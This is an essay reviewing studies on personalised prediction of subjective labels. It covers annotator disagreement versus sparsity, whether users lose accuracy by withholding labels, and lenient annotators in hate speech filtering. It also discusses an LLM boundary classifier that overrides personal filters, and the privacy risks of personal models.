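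### Few labels or unusual opinions?

Lowmanstone and colleagues tested both explanations on 46 English datasets with 15 algorithms. The datasets use ordered scales, from yes-or-no labels for hate speech to politeness scores of 0 to 24. The algorithms include networks with a head for each annotator and three simple averages: the mean of all ratings, of the annotator's ratings and of the text's ratings.

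They trained each algorithm on 95% of the labels, measured its error for each annotator on the rest, and fitted a regression:

error = α + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × test labels + noise

The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the scale's range. α has a separate value for each combination of algorithm and dataset, so the regression compares annotators only within the same combination. An annotator's disagreement score is the share of a text's other annotators who gave a different rating, averaged over the texts. Sparsity is the share of the dataset's texts that the annotator did not label. The last term is the logarithm of the number of test labels, included because people who label few texts are less likely to appear in the test data.

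| One standard deviation more of | Change in normalised squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

An increase of 0.025 is 0.4 squared points on a scale from 0 to 4. If the typical error is 1 point for an average annotator, it would be about 1.2 points for an annotator one standard deviation more contrarian. Sparsity had no significant effect.

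The effect of disagreement is partly built into one of the algorithms, because predicting a text's mean rating always produces the largest errors for people whose ratings are far from the mean. But the result held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out the averages, or any other family of algorithms, and when they resampled the families of datasets.

Some of these annotators may be labelling inconsistently rather than expressing unusual opinions. Someone who answers at random often disagrees with other people, and no model can predict their labels. Separating the two groups would require asking people to label the same texts twice, as Abercrombie and colleagues did.

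*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar pattern for texts. A model with a head for each annotator had an accuracy of 0.826 on posts where annotators agreed and 0.545 on disputed ones. But the study averaged the heads into a single prediction, so it doesn't show how well each head predicted its own annotator.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. This would partly defeat the purpose of collecting subjective labels, because strict guidelines can make annotators predictable by stopping them from giving their own opinions.

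### Why more labels can still help

The study compares different people, so its result for sparsity doesn't show that extra labels from the same person are useless. Suppose Ann has given 10 labels and Ben 100, and the model's error is 0.20 for both. Extra labels could still reduce the error for each of them if Ben is harder to predict. His error might have been 0.25 with 10 labels, and Ann's might fall to 0.15 with 100.

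Most experiments that varied the number of labels per person found that more labels helped, including those by Barreto and colleagues on simulated users and Sarumi and colleagues on small groups of annotators. Comparisons between people don't all agree with Lowmanstone and colleagues either. When Plepi and colleagues grouped Reddit commenters by number of training labels, accuracy was slightly higher in the groups with more labels (correlation about 0.2).

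Lowmanstone and colleagues' method also provides little evidence about people with very few labels. Only 5% of labels were in the test set, so someone with ten labels had about half a test label on average. The regression excluded annotators with no test labels, and the others counted in proportion to how many test labels they had, so the result mostly describes people who labelled a lot. The regression also assumes that every additional label has the same effect, but most of the benefit may come from the first ten or twenty.

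Partial pooling could produce the same pattern even if labels are valuable. The table shows the typical error in the estimated flag rate for two users from the earlier example, where the population average is 0.30.

| User's true flag rate | 5 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| 0.80 | 0.339 | 0.096 |

An extra 45 labels hardly matter for the typical user, because the population average is already a good guess. They remove most of the error for the unusual user, although the remaining error is almost twice the typical user's. Since most people are near the average, a study of the whole population would find that disagreement matters a lot and sparsity only a little. The regression has no term that multiplies disagreement by sparsity, so it can't show whether labels matter more for unusual users.

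Better models might also reduce the gap. Cai and colleagues found that giving hard-to-predict users more weight in training made little difference. *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (2024) reports that locally adapted recommender models improved results for both niche and mainstream users.

It is unclear how small the gap should be. Xu and Jurgens point out that most fairness evaluations in this field report differences between people without saying which differences would be unfair. Equal error for everyone is an unrealistic target, because some people contradict themselves more than others.

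### Should people withhold their labels?

Lowmanstone and colleagues also address people who want to keep their data private. Their introduction says that people who share little will not get worse predictions than people who share a lot. Their conclusion says, more cautiously, that withholding data is "unlikely to significantly harm performance", but a correlational study can't confirm this.

A direct test has to remove data from the same people and measure the effect. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) did this for recommender systems in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*. They took MovieLens users with at least 45 ratings and hid most of the ratings from the system. With matrix factorisation, the typical error was 0.818 stars when the system used all of a user's available ratings, 0.828 with 15 random ones and 0.876 with only one. Hiding about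 79% of the data therefore raised the typical error by 0.01 stars. The error rose more when the model had no user and item biases, which suggests that these simple terms accounted for much of the model's accuracy.

Some individuals had substantial losses that did not show in the averages. With a method that predicts from the ratings of similar users, losses varied more among people who resembled few others. Biega and colleagues suggest that someone who resembles many users will get accurate predictions whichever ratings they hide. This is only a tendency, since the six user characteristics the study examined, including similarity, together explained no more than about a tenth of the variation in losses for this method.

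In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) looked for the smallest part of each person's history that would preserve 98% of the quality of that person's recommendations. One algorithm needed between 49% and 67% of the data, depending on the dataset, and a simpler one needed between 16% and 49%. People with equally long histories differed greatly in how much the system could discard. The researchers suspect that people with niche or changing tastes need more data, but they did not measure taste. Their best methods chose what to discard by testing the effect of each removal, which someone deciding what to keep private can't do.

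Withholding labels is therefore reasonable for people with ordinary opinions but risky for dissenters. In the flag-rate example, giving five labels instead of 50 raises the typical user's error by 0.014 and the unusual user's by 0.243. Users may not know which group they belong to, since most people never see how others labelled the same comments.

### When an accurate prediction lets hate speech through

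Some people disagree with the majority because they tolerate abuse, and an accurate filter for such a person will let abuse through. To measure how often this happens, Moscato and colleagues trained a model with a head for each annotator on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data and compared it with a model trained on majority votes. They also identified 155 very lenient annotators, who on more than half of the comments they rated had answered "not hateful" when the most common label was "hateful".

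The researchers used HateCheck, a test suite of short, hand-written examples, to see whether the models would miss hate speech that is probably illegal. It has 2,563 hateful texts, such as a threat to shoot Muslims, and 1,165 that are not hateful, such as the same threat aimed at "you". The boundary classifier in the last row is a separate model that Moscato and colleagues built to recognise illegal hate speech.

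| Model | Macro F1 on people's own labels: all | Macro F1: most lenient | Recall on HateCheck: all | Recall: most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.690 | 0.544 | 0.941 | – |
| Personal | 0.746 | 0.673 | 0.842 | 0.418 |
| Boundary classifier alone | 0.579 | 0.634 | 0.996 | – |

Personalisation helped the most lenient annotators more than anyone else, raising their macro F1 by 0.129. But their classifier heads missed more than half of the clear-cut hate speech. The majority model's misses were mostly hate with unusual spelling or implicit insults, whereas the personal model also missed some threats.

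For 62% of the lenient annotators, the personal model predicted "not hateful" for all their test comments. It had learned that these people rarely flag anything, but that is not evidence that they would accept a threat of violence. Their heads may also have had less training, because Moscato and colleagues required at least 35 training labels from the other annotators but included lenient ones with as few as 12. The recall of 0.418 may therefore partly reflect sparse labels.

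Recall fell from 0.941 with the majority model to 0.842 with the personal model, but the majority model's macro F1 on HateCheck was only 0.613, which implies that it flagged about 72% of the texts that were not hate speech. The personal model flagged fewer texts, both hateful and non-hateful, and had a higher macro F1, at 0.644. Both models had learned to detect toxicity, and a threat to shoot "you" is toxic even though HateCheck counts it as not hateful.

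### Overriding the personal model

Moscato and colleagues' remedy is to let the boundary classifier overrule the personal model. It is a small OpenAI language model with a prompt that describes EU law on hate speech. For each comment, it answers whether the text breaks the law and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. The filter then hides a comment if either

- the user's own model flags it, or
- the boundary classifier calls it illegal with a confidence of at least t.

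Suppose the user's model accepts a comment and the classifier labels it illegal with a confidence of 90. The filter hides the comment if t = 85 and shows it if t = 95. The override never reveals a comment that the user's model would hide.

The next table shows the results on the toxicity data. An annotator gains if the overrides raise the filter's F1 against their own labels, and loses if the overrides lower it.

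| Threshold t | Annotators with an override | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 85 | 33.0% | 17.3% | 15.6% |

At a threshold of 85, the median gain was 0.10 and the median loss was 0.07. Each annotator had only about 12 test comments, so a single override can cause a change of that size. The average F1 per annotator changed by less than 1% at every threshold. It fell slightly for the lenient annotators, but not significantly at the 5% level.

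At a threshold of 85, the filter overrode at least one prediction for 42% of lenient annotators and 31% of the others. Because the others were far more numerous, they made up most of the people affected. Predictions improved for about half of those affected, so many of the overrides must have corrected the personal model's mistakes.

On HateCheck, the overrides raised macro F1 for the lenient annotators by more than 30 points. This was almost guaranteed, because the boundary classifier gets nearly all of HateCheck right by itself, as Moscato and colleagues acknowledge.

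### Should personal prediction have limits?

The argument for overriding personal predictions has four premises:

1. Some content is unacceptable whoever reads it.
2. Showing it to readers who tolerate it does harm.
3. A classifier can recognise this content reliably.
4. Overriding personal predictions costs other users little.

The threshold results support the fourth premise, at least for this dataset. Moscato and colleagues warn that the downside could be greater on a platform with many extremist users. The other three premises are easier to dispute.

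#### Who sets the boundary

Many people would agree that some content is unacceptable for everyone but disagree about which content. Moscato and colleagues use the law as a minimum and allow platforms to be stricter. But laws differ between countries, and the United States has no equivalent of the EU's rules. Even within the EU, the rules need interpreting. The definition they quote covers incitement against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. In their prompt, they add sex, gender, sexual orientation, age and disability, citing a later directive and the laws of member states.

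The method will also enforce any rule its operator writes. A government could use it to hide criticism of officials from everyone, including people who want to read it. Moscato and colleagues recognise the related risk that someone could use the system to weaken enforcement. The boundary therefore needs to be public and open to challenge, and a high accuracy score doesn't ensure that it is.

#### Whether a test suite can stand for the law

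The boundary classifier recognises blatant, hand-written examples with a recall of 0.996, but this doesn't show that it can tell legal posts from illegal ones. Moscato and colleagues know of no dataset labelled for whether content breaks the EU's rules, so they chose HateCheck as an approximation. HateCheck's examples are deliberately clear, while real cases can depend on context, such as whether a post quotes a slur to condemn it. Without legal labels for the real comments, nobody knows how many of the overrides were correct.

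The confidence threshold doesn't solve this problem. On the toxicity data, the classifier was less confident about comments that annotators disagreed about. A high threshold therefore tends to restrict overrides to cases where people agree, but people can agree that a legal comment is vile.

#### Whether one reader's filter harms anyone else

There is a good case that a tolerant user harms nobody by reading insults, since a personal filter decides only what its user sees and the target can use a stricter one. The case is much weaker for incitement, where the danger is that a reader will act on it. A reader's tolerance of incitement is no evidence that it is safe to show them, and may even be a warning sign.

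Moscato and colleagues say that fully personalised filters could let illegal hate speech spread among users who tolerate it. This harm is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it, because they measured only how the models labelled comments and didn't test whether people shared more of them or behaved differently.

The risk is more direct when a personal model shapes what a chatbot writes. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences and found that personalisation could increase safety misalignment by up to 20%. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) answers the objection that personalisation undermines shared standards of accountability and fair treatment by arguing that it can operate within universal safety limits. That shows personalisation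 is compatible with such limits but leaves open where they should be.

If content is illegal to publish, the platform should normally remove it for everyone, after a process that lets its author appeal, rather than rely on personal filters. The boundary classifier could help by sending likely violations for review and hiding the most dangerous ones in the meantime. For everything else, the user's preference should usually decide, and they should be able to correct the filter. In *Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of personal moderation on Instagram, users wanted to review and reverse the filter's decisions. The study recommends a folder where they can see everything it has hidden.

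### What a personal model reveals

A personal model can reveal its user's views, an objection that legal limits don't address. Several studies that Xu and Jurgens review found that people's judgements of toxicity are related to their political and racial attitudes, so a model that predicts those judgements well has probably learned something about the attitudes too. Anyone who controls the model could give it a hundred invented comments about immigration or religion and see what reaction it predicts from the user to each. This could expose political views that the user, who agreed only to label a few comments for a filter, never agreed to share.

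Not collecting demographics doesn't solve this. Lowmanstone and colleagues used only algorithms that learn from people's ratings, because of concerns about using demographic data to predict behaviour. But ratings can carry some of the same information. For example, Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles, which came from answers to opinion polls, largely separated liberals from conservatives. Toxicity ratings probably reveal less than poll answers do.

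The weakest personal models, fitted to perhaps ten labels, reveal little about someone. A personal threshold, for example, shows only how strict they are. The privacy risk grows as models improve, because a filter can't reliably predict that someone will object to insults about Islam but not Christianity without revealing that difference. Poor predictions can also cause harm if an employer or government treats a wrong guess about someone's views as fact.

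Labels can also help identify people. Biega and colleagues note that other researchers had identified people in film-rating data by linking it with public information. They measured this risk for each user by the size of the smallest set of films that only that user had rated in full. Selecting ratings of widely rated films made people harder to identify than selecting their favourites. A comment filter could reduce the risk by asking every new user about the same comments, so that the choice of comments identifies nobody. Users' answers could still identify them, because ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible patterns and people with unusual opinions have the rarest ones.

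European data protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for a specified purpose. Biega and colleagues say that "improving user experience" is generally too vague to count as a specified purpose. A filter's designer could set a target for accuracy, stop asking for labels once a user's predictions reach it, and delete the labels after fitting the model. That would reduce stored data, but anyone with access to the fitted model could still use it to predict the user's views. Storing the user's parameters only on their device would make this much harder.
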